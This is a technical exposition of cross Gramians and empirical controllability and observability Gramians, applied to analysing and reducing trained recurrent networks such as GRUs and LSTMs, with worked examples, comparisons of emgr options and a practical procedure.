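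With one input and one output, the absolute values of its eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values. To see why, let $R = [B,\ AB,\ A^2B, \ldots]$ and let $O$ be the matrix with rows $C, CA, CA^2, \ldots$. Then $P = RR^\top$, $Q = O^\top O$ and $X = RO$. Multiplying in the other order gives the Hankel matrix $OR$, whose entries are $CA^{i+j}B$. Each entry is a single number that depends only on $i+j$, so the matrix is symmetric and $OR = R^\top O^\top$. Therefore

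$$X^2 = R\,(OR)\,O = R R^\top O^\top O = PQ.$$

*Cross-Gramian-Based Dominant Subspaces* (Benner and Himpe, 2018) gives the same argument in continuous time. The eigenvalues of $PQ$ are the squared Hankel singular values, so those of $X$ are the Hankel singular values up to sign. The proof still works if we truncate all three sums after the same number of terms.

For the two-unit network of the earlier sections,

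$$X \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.526 & 0.018 \\ 1.818 & 0.133 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 0.597 and 0.062, as expected. The large entry at the bottom left combines unit 2's strong input connection with unit 1's strong output connection.

A change of coordinates $h = Tz$ turns $X$ into $T^{-1}XT$, which has the same eigenvalues. We can also use the eigenvectors of $X$ in place of the balancing transformation. If we keep only the leading eigenvector, we get the same one-unit network as balanced truncation, with an output of 1.096 for a constant input of 1.

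Software often uses the singular values of $X$ instead, and these depend on the coordinates. In the example they are 1.90 and 0.020, which greatly exaggerates the gap between the two directions. Benner and Himpe associate the left singular vectors with controllability and the right ones with observability. The leading left vector lies 16 degrees from unit 2's axis, and the leading right vector lies 4 degrees from unit 1's. Himpe and Ohlberger's 2014 method projects onto the left vectors alone, because using both sets can produce an unstable model. The full two-unit network outputs 1.2. Projecting onto the left vector alone gives 0.79, and using both vectors gives 1.03.

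### The empirical version

The empirical cross Gramian multiplies state responses to input pulses by output responses to changes in the starting state. Let $h^{am}$ be the state after a pulse of size $c_m$ in input $a$, and let $y^{jl}$ be the output when the network starts at $h^* + d_l e_j$. Without rotations, and in discrete time, the definition is

$$\hat X_{ij} = \frac{1}{ML}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{c_m d_l}\sum_{a=1}^{p}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(h^{am}_i(t+1)-h^*_i\big)\big(y^{jl}_a(t)-y^*_a\big).$$

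In a linear network the scales cancel, and the sum over $a$ turns each term into an entry of $A^tBCA^t$. The result is the first $N$ terms of the series for $X$.

These are the same runs that the controllability and observability Gramians use, so an analyst who has saved the runs can compute $\hat X$ with no further simulation. Computing $\hat X$ alone still requires both sets of runs. The cross Gramian therefore avoids the balancing step but not the simulations, which usually take more compute.

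Himpe and Ohlberger's definition for sampled data multiplies states and outputs recorded at the same time. This causes little error when the time steps are short, but in a recurrent network, where the state responses have to start at $h(1)$, it gives $XA$ instead of $X$. The eigenvalues in the two-unit example then fall to 0.507 and 0.033.

Their definition also divides by the number of inputs, as does the one in Himpe's description of emgr. For a linear network with $p$ inputs, this makes the matrix $p$ times too small. The published proof of equality treats each channel's contribution as the whole of $BC$, when only the sum over channels equals $BC$. The extra factor does not change the ranking of directions, but it does affect comparisons with Hankel singular values.

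The trace gives a quick check for both errors. In continuous time, Himpe and Ohlberger show that it equals half the system's gain. For one input and one output, the gain is the steady output for a constant input of 1. In discrete time, the trace is the sum of $CA^{2k}B$ over all $k$. For one input and one output, this is the sum of the outputs at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on after a unit pulse. For the two-unit network, this sum is 0.660, which matches the sum of the eigenvalues.

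In nonlinear networks, $\hat X$ can also miss a direction that stores the size of an input but not its sign. Because the formula combines every input scale with every starting-state scale, it is equivalent to averaging the scaled responses and then multiplying, whereas the other two Gramians multiply and then average. Suppose a gated unit rises by 0.3 after a pulse of +1 and also after a pulse of −1. Each run contributes 0.09 to the controllability Gramian, but for the cross Gramian the scaled responses are 0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero. This can happen with emgr's default settings, which use both signs.

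### Equal numbers and symmetry

The product $BC$ exists only if the network has equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Even then, it combines input 1 with output 1, input 2 with output 2 and so on, and leaves out all other pairs. The eigenvalue result also requires $CA^kB$ to be symmetric for every $k$, which means that a pulse in input $a$ affects output $b$ exactly as a pulse in input $b$ affects output $a$. Any linear system with one input and one output meets this condition, as do some electrical circuits.

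Trained networks seldom have both equal numbers of inputs and outputs and symmetric responses. A network that reads three sensors and chooses among ten classes has unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. A character-level language model may have one input and one output per character, but its responses are not symmetric, and ordinary training does nothing to encourage symmetry. In English, for example, a "q" makes a "u" likely to come next, but a "u" does not do the same for a "q".

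When the symmetry condition fails, the eigenvalues of the cross Gramian can be far from the Hankel singular values. One example is a single unit $h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + u_1(t)$ with a second input that has no effect, where output 1 is always zero and output 2 equals $h$. Both ordinary Gramians are 5.26, and so is the Hankel singular value. But the only path runs from input 1 to output 2, so $BC = 0$ and the cross Gramian is zero.

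### The non-symmetric variant

Himpe and Ohlberger (2015), in *A Note on the Cross Gramian for Non-Symmetric Systems*, proposed a version that works for any number of inputs and outputs. They add up the cross Gramians of all input-output pairs. If $b_i$ is column $i$ of $B$ and $c_j$ is row $j$ of $C$, then

$$Z = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k b_i c_j A^k = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k \Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j c_j\Big) A^k.$$

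$Z$ is the cross Gramian of a network with one input and one output. Himpe and Ohlberger call this network the average system, although its weights are sums. The empirical version makes the same change to the formula for $\hat X$ and needs no new runs. In the single-unit example it gives the correct value of 5.26. Himpe and Ohlberger acknowledge that $Z$ is generally no longer related to the Hankel singular values and does not reduce to $X$ for symmetric systems.

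The definition also shows how $Z$ can fail. In a two-class classifier, the logits, which are the raw scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities, may have opposite readout rows, $c$ and $-c$. These rows sum to zero, so $Z$ is zero for any $A$ and $B$. If we give the two-unit network the readout rows $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, $Z$ is zero even though the state is more visible in the output than before. The observability Gramian doubles, and the Hankel singular values rise to 0.845 and 0.088.

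The problem extends to softmax classifiers with any number of classes. $Z$ depends on the outputs only through their sum, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A change in the state can therefore alter the sum of the logits without affecting the network's predictions, or change the predictions without altering the sum. Training does not correct this, because the gradients of the readout rows add up to zero under the usual cross-entropy loss, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the rows at its random initial value. Using the probabilities as outputs is even worse, because they always add up to 1. Their deviations cancel exactly, and the empirical $Z$ is zero for every such classifier, linear or not.

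Inputs can also cancel. A network that compares evidence for "left" with evidence for "right" may have two opposite input columns. Himpe and Ohlberger tested $Z$ on linear systems with random input and output matrices, where exact cancellation is unlikely. Since version 5.7, emgr has also offered an "average observability Gramian", which Himpe explains adds all the outputs together, so it also vanishes when the logits are opposed.

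### Ways around the cancellation

For two classes, the easiest solution is to use the difference between the logits as the output. In the example above, dividing this difference by $\sqrt2$ gives a cross Gramian with the correct eigenvalues, 0.845 and 0.088. This works because the example has only one input.

A more general solution is to keep a separate matrix $X^{ij}$ for each input-output pair. Each pair is a system with one input and one output, so the identity $X^2 = PQ$ applies to it. As Himpe and Ohlberger show, adding the squares gives

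$$\sum_i\sum_j \big(X^{ij}\big)^2 = PQ.$$

Opposed logits no longer cancel, because $X$ and $-X$ have the same square. Himpe and Ohlberger decided against this method because squaring so many matrices is inefficient. But a network with 3 inputs, 10 outputs and 256 units has only 30 matrices, one for each input-output pair, with 65,536 entries each, and the method uses the same simulations as before. A language model with 10,000 input words and 10,000 output words would have 100 million matrices.

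For a linear network, multiplying $\hat P$ by $\hat Q$ gives the same product with less work. The separate matrices are therefore most useful for finding which input affects which output, and through which directions of the hidden state.

Older solutions change the system so that it meets the symmetry condition. J. A. De Abreu-Garcia and F. W. Fairman inserted an orthogonal matrix $U$ between $B$ and $C$. In the single-unit example, a $U$ that swaps the two channels is enough. But a suitable $U$ exists only for a limited class of systems.

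Another approach embeds the network in a larger symmetric system with the same hidden state. This requires a symmetric matrix $J$ with $AJ = JA^\top$, which supplies extra input columns $JC^\top$ and extra output rows $B^\top J^{-1}$. Himpe and Ohlberger (2013), in *Model Reduction for Complex Hyperbolic Networks*, used this approach on a simulated network of 64 nodes whose connections were the same in both directions, so $J$ was the identity. They warn that finding and inverting $J$ can take a lot of computation when $A$ is not symmetric, as is usual in a trained network. The added inputs and outputs also change the system, so the eigenvalues of its cross Gramian only approximate the original Hankel singular values. Both methods apply only to linear systems.

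### Computing it column by column

The $n \times n$ cross Gramian takes little memory for a network of ordinary size. For a 256-unit LSTM, it takes about 1 megabyte in single precision. For a 4,096-unit LSTM, it takes 268 megabytes, and storing a thousand of them for different operating points would take 268 gigabytes.

Computing column $j$ of $\hat X$ requires only the responses to the input pulses and the runs that start along direction $j$. A program can therefore store the input responses, then compute, use and discard one column at a time. As Himpe notes, several machines can also compute different columns without exchanging data. The observability Gramian does not split this way, because each of its entries compares runs from two starting directions.

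*Hierarchical Approximate Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2016) describes how to extract the important directions without storing the full matrix. The method divides the columns into blocks and computes a singular value decomposition of each. It keeps each block's leading left singular vectors, scaled by their singular values, then combines the scaled vectors from all the blocks and decomposes them again. The paper tested this on a synthetic linear model with 10,000 state variables, one input and one output, dividing the cross Gramian into 100 blocks of 100 columns. An ordinary decomposition took about 50 minutes. The block method was roughly a thousand times faster, and its reduced models had no larger output errors. The basic method returns only the left singular vectors, but it can also keep track of the right ones.

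Short runs allow a simpler way to save memory. The averaged, scaled state responses form the columns of a matrix $D$, with one column for each channel and time step, and the matching output responses form the rows of a matrix $Y$. Then $\hat X = DY$, and $D$ and $Y$ can be stored instead of their product. For 8,192 state variables, 3 channels and 100 steps, $D$ and $Y$ together hold 4.9 million numbers, compared with 67 million in $\hat X$. The products $DY$ and $YD$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and $YD$ is only $300 \times 300$. The synthetic model above ran for 100 steps with one channel, so $D$ and $Y$ would have held about 2 million numbers instead of 100 million.

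The saving shrinks as the horizon or the number of channels grows. Benner and Himpe observe that a good low-rank approximation usually needs a higher rank when a system has more independent inputs and outputs or a less symmetric $A$.

For linear networks, the "empirical linear cross Gramian" replaces the $n$ starting-state runs with one run per output of a second network, whose recurrent matrix is $A^\top$ and whose input matrix is $C^\top$. With 3 inputs and 3 outputs, this method takes six runs in total, regardless of the number of hidden units. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020) also gives a form for unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. A tanh or gated network has no single matrix $A$ to transpose, so the method applies only after linearisation.

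## Choosing directions, scales, rotations and the operating point

In a linear network, the size and direction of the perturbations cancel out of the empirical Gramians. In a trained network they do not, so the result depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the weights. Adding tanh to the two-unit network of the earlier sections is enough to show this:

$$h_1(t+1) = \tanh(0.9\,h_1(t) + 0.1\,u(t)), \quad h_2(t+1) = \tanh(0.5\,h_2(t) + u(t)), \quad y(t) = h_1(t) + 0.1\,h_2(t).$$

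### Scale and saturation

If the network rests at zero and receives a pulse of size $c$, unit 2 jumps to $\tanh(c)$, which is below 1 for any pulse size. After a pulse of 3, unit 2's states are 0.995, 0.460, 0.226, 0.113 and so on, and their squares add up to 1.27. Dividing by $c^2 = 9$ gives a controllability entry of 0.141, compared with 1.33 for very small pulses. Unit 1 receives only a tenth of the pulse, so it saturates at much larger pulse sizes.

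| Pulse size | Unit 1's entry | Unit 2's entry | Ratio of unit 2 to unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-pulse limit | 0.0526 | 1.333 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.0516 | 0.755 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.0450 | 0.141 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.0193 | 0.0128 | 0.67 |

With a pulse of 10, unit 1 has the larger entry, although the weights are the same in every row. Each row is a correct measurement for inputs the size of its pulse. If the network's real inputs never exceed 1, the last two rows describe behaviour that won't occur in use.

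Perturbations of the starting state saturate in the same way. Starting unit 1 at 1, the edge of tanh's range, gives an observability entry of 2.77, about half the linear value of 5.26.

The usual remedy is to average over several scales, but the average depends on which scales are used. In Himpe's emgr toolbox, the user sets a maximum size and picks a sequence of fractions of it. By default, the toolbox uses only the maximum. The table below shows the results of each option for the tanh network with a maximum pulse of 3.

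| emgr option | Fractions of the maximum | Unit 1's entry | Unit 2's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| Linear | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| Geometric | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.051 | 1.01 |
| Sparse | 0.01, 0.5, 0.99, 1 | 0.048 | 0.52 |

Unit 2's entry varies by a factor of seven. The logarithmic sequence comes closest to the linear value because three of its four pulses are 0.3 or smaller, and dividing by $c^2$ gives their responses as much weight as the response to the largest pulse. The choice of scales therefore determines how much weight each degree of saturation receives.

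Using only one scale can make the reduced model unstable, which is a worse problem than a biased entry. Condon and Ivanov found this for some single pulse sizes, such as 0.20 and 0.22, when they reduced a model of a nonlinear electrical circuit.

The maximum should come from the system's own behaviour. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems*, simulated 100 short circuits at random places in a power grid and recorded how far each variable moved relative to its steady value. For each type of variable, they took the largest change at each generator or connection point, averaged these, and doubled the result to allow for disturbances outside the sample. The resulting ranges were 0.5 per cent for the speed of a generator's rotor and 90 per cent for its angle, so a common scale would have been far too large for the speed or far too small for the angle.

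The same procedure works for a recurrent network, with task sequences in place of short circuits. Qi and colleagues divide each variable by its steady value, but a hidden unit's steady value is often near zero, so it is safer to divide by the unit's standard deviation over the task.

Qi and colleagues also repeated their reduction with linear and geometric sequences of scales, and with the ranges halved and doubled. The error in rotor speed barely changed. The error in rotor angle varied between 0.028 and 0.047, and the doubled ranges gave the smallest errors. Qi and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to the choice of scales. Their evidence comes from a single simulated grid with one test fault, but it suggests that changing the scales can alter the entries of a Gramian more than the reduced model built from it.

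### The operating point

The operating point can also saturate the units, even when the pulses are tiny. With a constant input of 1, the two-unit tanh network settles at about $(0.50, 0.90)$, where the slope of tanh is 0.75 for unit 1 and 0.20 for unit 2. Small pulses around this state give controllability entries of 0.010 and 0.040, compared with 0.053 and 1.33 around zero. With a constant input of 2, the entries are 0.0043 and 0.0007, so unit 1 now has the larger entry.

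A constant input also shortens unit 1's memory. At rest, the unit keeps 90 per cent of a small disturbance at each step, compared with 67 per cent under a constant input of 1 and 51 per cent under an input of 2. An analyst who studies the network only at its zero-input fixed point may therefore overestimate how long its memory lasts during the task.

Himpe describes empirical Gramians as, in practice, averaging over several linearisation points in an operating region. This is useful for model reduction, because one reduced model has to work everywhere in the region. But the average can hide differences between operating points that matter for understanding a network. For example, unit 2's entries at inputs of 0 and 2 average 0.67, which doesn't show that the unit hardly responds at one of the two points. Computing a separate matrix for each operating point keeps this information.

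During a task, the operating point is usually a trajectory, because the inputs keep changing. The analyst then runs the network twice on the same input sequence, with and without the perturbation, and uses the difference between the two runs. *Ranking the Parameters Shaping Grid Dynamics* (2026) defines Gramians for power grids from small variations along a trajectory. Its observability Gramian is the limit of the empirical one as the perturbations shrink. Its controllability Gramian adds up the effects of pulses at every earlier time, which avoids the mismatch that Condon and Ivanov found in time-varying systems. The paper claims this result only near the trajectory and leaves global controllability open.

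For a recurrent network, estimating the controllability Gramian at step $t$ requires pulses at each preceding step, with the state recorded at step $t$ in every run. With 3 inputs, 50 preceding steps, two signs and two scales, this takes 600 runs.

Observability runs also need the task's inputs to describe the task, because inputs control the gates in a gated network. By default, emgr applies no extra input while it perturbs the state, though an option adds one. Suppose a unit holds its value until a reset symbol arrives, and the output equals that value. Without input, a change of 1 in the state adds 1 to the observability sum at every step, so the sum grows without limit. If a reset arrives after three steps, the sum stops at 3.

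### Directions

The simplest choice is to perturb one unit at a time, as *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (2025) does with small positive and negative changes to each coordinate of the initial state. In a trained network, single units are easy to name and compare. In a tanh network, unit directions also differ from other directions because each unit saturates separately.

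Changing a single unit can create a state that never occurs. Van den Berg and Bosgra raised this problem for chemical concentrations, and in recurrent networks its form depends on the architecture. A GRU (gated recurrent unit, a network with gates but no separate cell state) computes each new value as a weighted average of the old value and a tanh output. A value that starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there, and a perturbation that pushes it outside that range creates a state the network cannot reach. In an LSTM, each output value is a gate between 0 and 1 multiplied by the tanh of the cell value. If a cell value is 0.1, the matching output value cannot exceed 0.0997, so raising the output by 0.2 while holding the cell value fixed creates a pair that no input could produce.

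Even a state within the limits may never occur during the task. If two units always rise and fall together, raising one alone produces such a state. The later weights were never trained on it, so the response may be large for reasons unrelated to the task.

Perturbing along the principal components of task activity reduces this risk. The analyst records hidden states during the task, finds the directions of greatest variance, and moves the state along each one in proportion to the standard deviation of the activity in that direction. This keeps the perturbed states near the recorded ones, but if the recorded states lie on a curve, a straight step can still leave it. To check how far a perturbed state has strayed, the analyst can compare its distance to the nearest recorded state with the usual distance between recorded neighbours.

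Such directions also have theoretical support when there is time for only a few runs. *Non-Intrusive Balancing for Data-Driven Model Reduction with Oblique Projections* (Padovan, 2026) considers a linear system where the only thing known about the outputs is an upper limit $\gamma$ on the size of $Q$. If only $\ell$ starting directions are available, choosing the top $\ell$ eigenvectors of $P$ minimises the largest possible error in the Hankel matrix. That error is $\sqrt{\gamma\lambda_{\ell+1}}$, where $\lambda_{\ell+1}$ is the first eigenvalue left out. Padovan approximates these eigenvectors with states taken from the impulse responses. The later part of each stored response then serves as an observability run without a new simulation. It has to be rescaled to a standard starting size, which is exact only for a linear system.

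Measuring observability only along the top eigenvectors of $P$ is the best choice in the worst case, but it can still be a poor one because it misses directions with little variance and a strong effect on the output. In the linear two-unit network, the top eigenvector of $P$ lies 8 degrees from unit 2's axis, while the output depends mostly on unit 1. Measuring observability along that eigenvector alone gives a leading Hankel singular value of 0.470 instead of 0.597. The resulting one-unit network outputs 0.48 for a constant input of 1, compared with 1.2 for the full network and 1.096 for proper balanced truncation.

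For a network of a few hundred units, all the runs fit in one batch, so the analyst can perturb every principal component, including the weak ones, each within its own range. Larger perturbations along the weak components can produce states the task never visits. Those states are of little use for compressing a network for a fixed task, but an analyst may need them to predict what would happen after an intervention on the hidden state.

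### Rotations

emgr uses only the identity and its negative instead of general rotations. Himpe traces this restriction to a suggestion by Lall, Marsden and Glavaski, notes that it simplifies the computation, and considers it sufficient in many cases. Qi and colleagues made the same choice.

The negative identity is worth including only where the network's responses to $c$ and $-c$ are not mirror images. A tanh network without biases, resting at zero with no input, gives mirror-image responses, so the second run adds nothing. Around any other operating point, the responses can differ in more than sign.

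Perturbing one unit at a time misses any effect that requires two units to change together. Such effects are common in a GRU or LSTM because gates multiply one quantity by another. For example, suppose a network rests at zero, unit 3 computes $h_3(t+1) = h_1(t)h_2(t)$, the output is $h_3$, and units 1 and 2 return to zero one step after being perturbed. Changing unit 1 or unit 2 alone leaves the product at zero, so both have observability entries of zero at every scale and sign.

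Rotating the first two directions by 45 degrees reveals the effect. The starting states become $c(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $c(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the outputs one step later are $c^2/2$ and $-c^2/2$. In the original coordinates, unit 1 then has an entry of $c^2/2$ and unit 2 has an entry of zero. Reversing the second direction swaps the two entries. Because the units play identical roles, neither matrix alone describes them fairly, but the average of the two matrices gives each unit $c^2/4$. A single random rotation can therefore detect an interaction but assign it to the wrong unit.

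Changing one unit at a time misses the interaction only because both units rest at zero. If unit 1 rested at 0.5, changing unit 2 alone would change the product. Using several operating points from the task can therefore reveal some interactions that would otherwise require rotations.

Rotations also change the effective scale. A step of length $c$ along one unit moves that unit by $c$, but the same step spread evenly over $n$ units moves each by only $c/\sqrt n$. With a step of 1 and 256 units, each unit moves by 0.0625, so saturation almost disappears. In the two-unit tanh network, a 45-degree rotation raises unit 1's observability entry at scale 1 from 2.77 to 3.47, the same value that single-unit perturbations give at scale 0.707. The change comes entirely from scale because the two units do not interact. An analyst can isolate the effect of rotation in a larger network by comparing runs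 in which individual units move by similar amounts.

Rotations are often unnecessary for the input pulses. A network with one input has only the rotations 1 and −1. Rotating the inputs of a language model could produce a blend of hundreds of words, which a model that reads one vocabulary item at a time never receives.

### Pulses, steps and real inputs

Hahn and colleagues recommend an input shape that matches the system's typical inputs. If none of emgr's built-in inputs matches, users can supply their own function.

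In a saturating network, the effect of the input's shape depends on its size. In the linear two-unit network, step inputs gave the units nearly equal entries of 5.26 and 5.33, because the slow unit accumulates a lasting input. In the tanh version, a step input of size 3 gives 0.094 and 0.111, which are still nearly equal but about fifty times smaller. The input holds the network in saturation, where it settles within a few time steps and has little time to accumulate input.

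For many trained networks, neither shape resembles the data. For a language model, the natural perturbation is to replace one word and leave the rest of the sequence unchanged. If each word has its own input channel, the replacement lowers the old word's channel by 1 and raises the new word's channel by 1. A simulation can apply half of this change, but no text produces the resulting input.

Using realistic perturbations also addresses the classical Gramian's assumption that all inputs of equal energy are equally available. Suppose that the input changes have mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. In a linear network, averaging the responses without dividing by the pulse size gives

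$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B\,S\,B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

This is the controllability Gramian with the input channels weighted by their variances and covariances, so rare words contribute little. The drawback is that the result depends on the data set as well as the network.

According to *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation* (2025), empirical observability values can be misleading if the measured output jumps, as an angle does when it passes 360 degrees and returns to zero. A language model's top-ranked word also jumps, since a small change to the hidden state usually leaves it the same but occasionally replaces it. The logits are a better output to record because they change smoothly.

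### Horizon and centring

A perfect integrator is the simplest memory: $h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t)$, with $y = h$. An LSTM cell behaves almost like this when its forget gate, which sets how much of the old value survives, stays close to 1. After a pulse of size $c$, the state equals $c$ at every later step. Its time average is also $c$, so subtracting the average gives a controllability Gramian of zero. Subtracting the unperturbed run instead leaves $c$ at each step, so the Gramian after $N$ steps is $N$. The observability Gramian behaves the same way.

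The Gramian is correct to grow with the number of steps $N$. The lowest-energy way to reach a state $h^*$ in $N$ steps is to add $h^*/N$ at each step, which takes a total energy of $h^{*2}/N$. A Gramian of $N$ gives the same energy. Because the Gramian has no limit as $N$ increases, any reported value should be given with its horizon.

emgr has six centring options: zero, the steady state, the final state, the time average, the root mean square over time, and the midpoint between the largest and smallest values. After a positive pulse, the last four equal the integrator's constant response, so subtracting any of them removes it completely. After a negative pulse, the root mean square has the wrong sign, so subtracting it doubles the deviation. Only zero and the steady state preserve the memory of the pulse, and neither works when the unperturbed network's state is changing. In that case,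 the user has to subtract the unperturbed run in separate code.

Short runs also understate memory that fades slowly, as in the linear two-unit network, so the horizon should cover the time over which the task requires memory. Published horizons vary with the purpose. Qi and colleagues built a model from the first 5 seconds of responses and tested it over 15 seconds. The active-sensing simulations used windows of five time steps, which would be too few for a network that has to recall an item after fifty. Weighting options in emgr can emphasise later steps, which favours slow responses without lengthening the run.

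Unstable networks need a finite horizon, which Padovan suggests for systems that leave the origin and settle elsewhere. According to emgr's troubleshooting advice, very large or infinite entries usually indicate an unstable trajectory. Instability is harder to notice in a tanh network because its state is bounded. Suppose a perturbation of size $c = 0.001$ grows by 20 per cent per step. After about 38 steps it reaches a size of 1 and levels off, but dividing by $c^2$ multiplies its squared size by a million, so the resulting entry depends almost entirely on the choice of $c$.

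### Networks with more than one resting state

The network $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t) + u(t))$ can store one bit. Without input, it rests at about 0.957 or −0.957. From the lower state, a pulse of size $c$ moves it to $\tanh(c - 1.915)$. If $c$ is below about 1.915, this value is negative and the network returns to the lower state. If $c$ is larger, the value is positive and the network moves to the upper state and stays there.

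The table gives the controllability Gramian, which is a single number here, for pulses from the lower state. The centre is the unperturbed run.

| Pulse size | Final state | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-pulse limit | Lower | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | Lower | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 1.5 | Lower | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.9 | Lower | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | Upper | 16.1 | 89.4 |
| 3 | Upper | 8.1 | 40.7 |

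Below the threshold, the value depends on the pulse size but stops depending on the horizon once the response has died out. Above the threshold, the value grows with every step of the horizon. For a given horizon, it falls as the pulse gets larger, because the distance between the resting states is fixed while the divisor $c^2$ increases.

An average over scales mixes these two behaviours. With emgr's linear sequence and a maximum of 2, the positive pulses are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The average after 20 steps is 4.09, and the single run that flips the bit contributes 98 per cent of it. Lowering the maximum to 1.9 reduces the average to 0.34. Including negative pulses lowers the average further, because a pulse of −2 pushes the lower state deeper into saturation and moves it by only 0.04.

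Himpe warns that empirical Gramians give workable results only if the operating region contains a single steady state. If the runs are periodic or do not return to that state, Himpe expects the Gramians to perform like methods that balance a system over a limited time. Condon and Ivanov require each run to stay within the region from which the system returns to its original equilibrium. They recommend a separate analysis around each equilibrium if the system has several. The 7 per cent valve change in Hahn and colleagues' reactor test was close to the boundary of such a region, because changes above 8 per cent led to a very different steady state.

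Following this advice for the stored bit gives a Gramian of 0.007 around each resting state. This value is correct for small disturbances and shows that the memory resists noise. But it also suggests that inputs barely affect the unit, even though the unit's purpose is to flip when an input is large enough. That flip stores the information, and the condition that makes the Gramian well behaved excludes it.

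The practical solution is to keep the two kinds of run separate. The local Gramian describes how the network responds near each resting state, and the threshold of 1.915 is the pulse size needed to move between them. In a larger network, the analyst can sort the runs by final state and report the fraction of perturbations of each size that cause a switch.

Pulses near the threshold also need a longer horizon, because a slow return can look like a switch if the run is too short. After a pulse of 1, the deviation falls below 0.07 by the second step, but after a pulse of 1.9 it stays above 0.5 for six steps, because the state lands close to the boundary and leaves it slowly.

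### A procedure for a trained GRU or LSTM

The following procedure puts these choices together. Its last step matters most, because it can show that the earlier choices were wrong.

1. Define the full state. For a GRU, this is the hidden vector of every layer. For an LSTM, it is the hidden vector and the cell state of every layer. To check the definition, save the state in the middle of a sequence, reload it and continue with the same inputs. The outputs should match the original run exactly. For a classifier, use the logits as outputs and subtract their mean at each step, since only their differences matter.

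2. Run the network on task sequences and record its states. Compute each state variable's standard deviation and range, and the principal components. Divide each variable by its standard deviation, so that cell values and hidden values have comparable scales. Leave out variables that never change, and list them separately.

3. Choose operating points from the recorded sequences, including different stages of the task. Keep a separate matrix for each point until it is clear that the matrices agree.

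4. At each point, perturb the state in both directions along every unit or principal component, and continue with the real inputs. Subtract the outputs of the unperturbed run. For controllability, change the earlier inputs in ways that occur in the data, and record the change in the state.

5. Repeat this at several scales, such as 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, and do not average yet. Five scales and two signs require ten observability runs per state variable at each operating point. If the matrices agree at the small scales, the network is nearly linear there. A gradual decline at larger scales suggests saturation, and a sudden jump suggests a switch to another resting state. Scales that are too small can also fail, because rounding errors dominate the difference between the two runs.

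6. Double the horizon until the leading directions stop changing, or until it covers the longest delay in the task. If the entries keep growing, look for an integrator or a switch, and report the horizon with the result.

7. Test the matrix on perturbations that played no part in building it. For observability, choose new combinations of directions, intermediate scales and new sequences. Predict the total squared change in the output as $\delta^\top \hat Q\,\delta$, and compare it with the measured value. For controllability, apply new random input changes from the same distribution, and compare the average squared movement along a direction $v$ with $v^\top \hat P v$. As a baseline, repeat the predictions with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same trace. If $\hat Q$ or $\hat P$ does no better, its ranking of directions has no predictive value at that scale.

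In the two-unit tanh network, for example, perturbing each unit by 0.5 in both directions gives an observability Gramian with diagonal entries of 4.10 for unit 1 and 0.013 for unit 2, and an off-diagonal entry of 0.173. For a new starting state of $(0.4, 0.3)$, this matrix predicts an output energy of 0.70. The measured energy is 0.75, so the prediction is 7 per cent too low. The exact Gramian of the linear network predicts 0.89, which is 18 per cent too high.

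The stored bit clearly fails the same test. The average of 4.09 over four positive pulses predicts a state energy of 13.2 over 20 steps for a pulse of 1.8, but the measured energy is 1.6. For a pulse of 2.2, the predicted energy is 19.8, but the measured energy is 69.

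## What is proved for nonlinear systems

Empirical Gramians are exact for linear systems. *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics* (Kashima, 2016) found no theoretical basis for using them on nonlinear systems, although engineers had done so for years. Several theorems now supply part of that basis, but most describe a system only near one state or trajectory. The strongest theorems about recurrent networks concern whether inputs can reach a state, not how much input that takes.

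### Perturbing in both directions

The theory is most developed for the observability Gramian. Powel and Morgansen (2020), in *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems*, use the two-sided version described earlier, with perturbations of $\pm\varepsilon$. They work in continuous time but note that many of their deterministic results carry over to discrete time if sums replace integrals, which is the form used below.

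Let $y^{\pm i}(t)$ be the output at step $t$ after a start at $h_0 \pm \varepsilon e_i$, and let primes denote derivatives with respect to coordinate $i$ of the starting state. Taylor's theorem gives

$$y^{\pm i}(t) = y(t) \pm \varepsilon\, y'(t) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,y''(t) \pm \frac{\varepsilon^3}{6}\,y'''(t) + \dots$$

The terms in even powers of $\varepsilon$ have the same sign in both runs, so subtraction removes them:

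$$\frac{y^{+i}(t) - y^{-i}(t)}{2\varepsilon} = y'(t) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\,y'''(t) + \dots$$

A one-sided difference keeps the term $\varepsilon y''/2$, so its error shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For a tanh unit at 0.5 and a perturbation of 0.1, the two-sided estimate of the slope is 0.1 per cent too low and the one-sided estimate 4.7 per cent too low. Halving the perturbation cuts the two-sided error to about a quarter and the one-sided error to about half.

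As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the two-sided Gramian therefore approaches $\sum_t J_t^\top J_t$, where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output at step $t$ with respect to the starting state. Powel and Morgansen's main theorem is that if this limit has full rank for at least one input sequence, the system is weakly observable at $h_0$. This means that for every other starting state in some neighbourhood of $h_0$, some input sequence makes its outputs differ from those of $h_0$. The theorem holds because full rank makes every small change to the starting state alter the outputs to first order, and for small enough changes the higher-order terms cannot cancel this effect.

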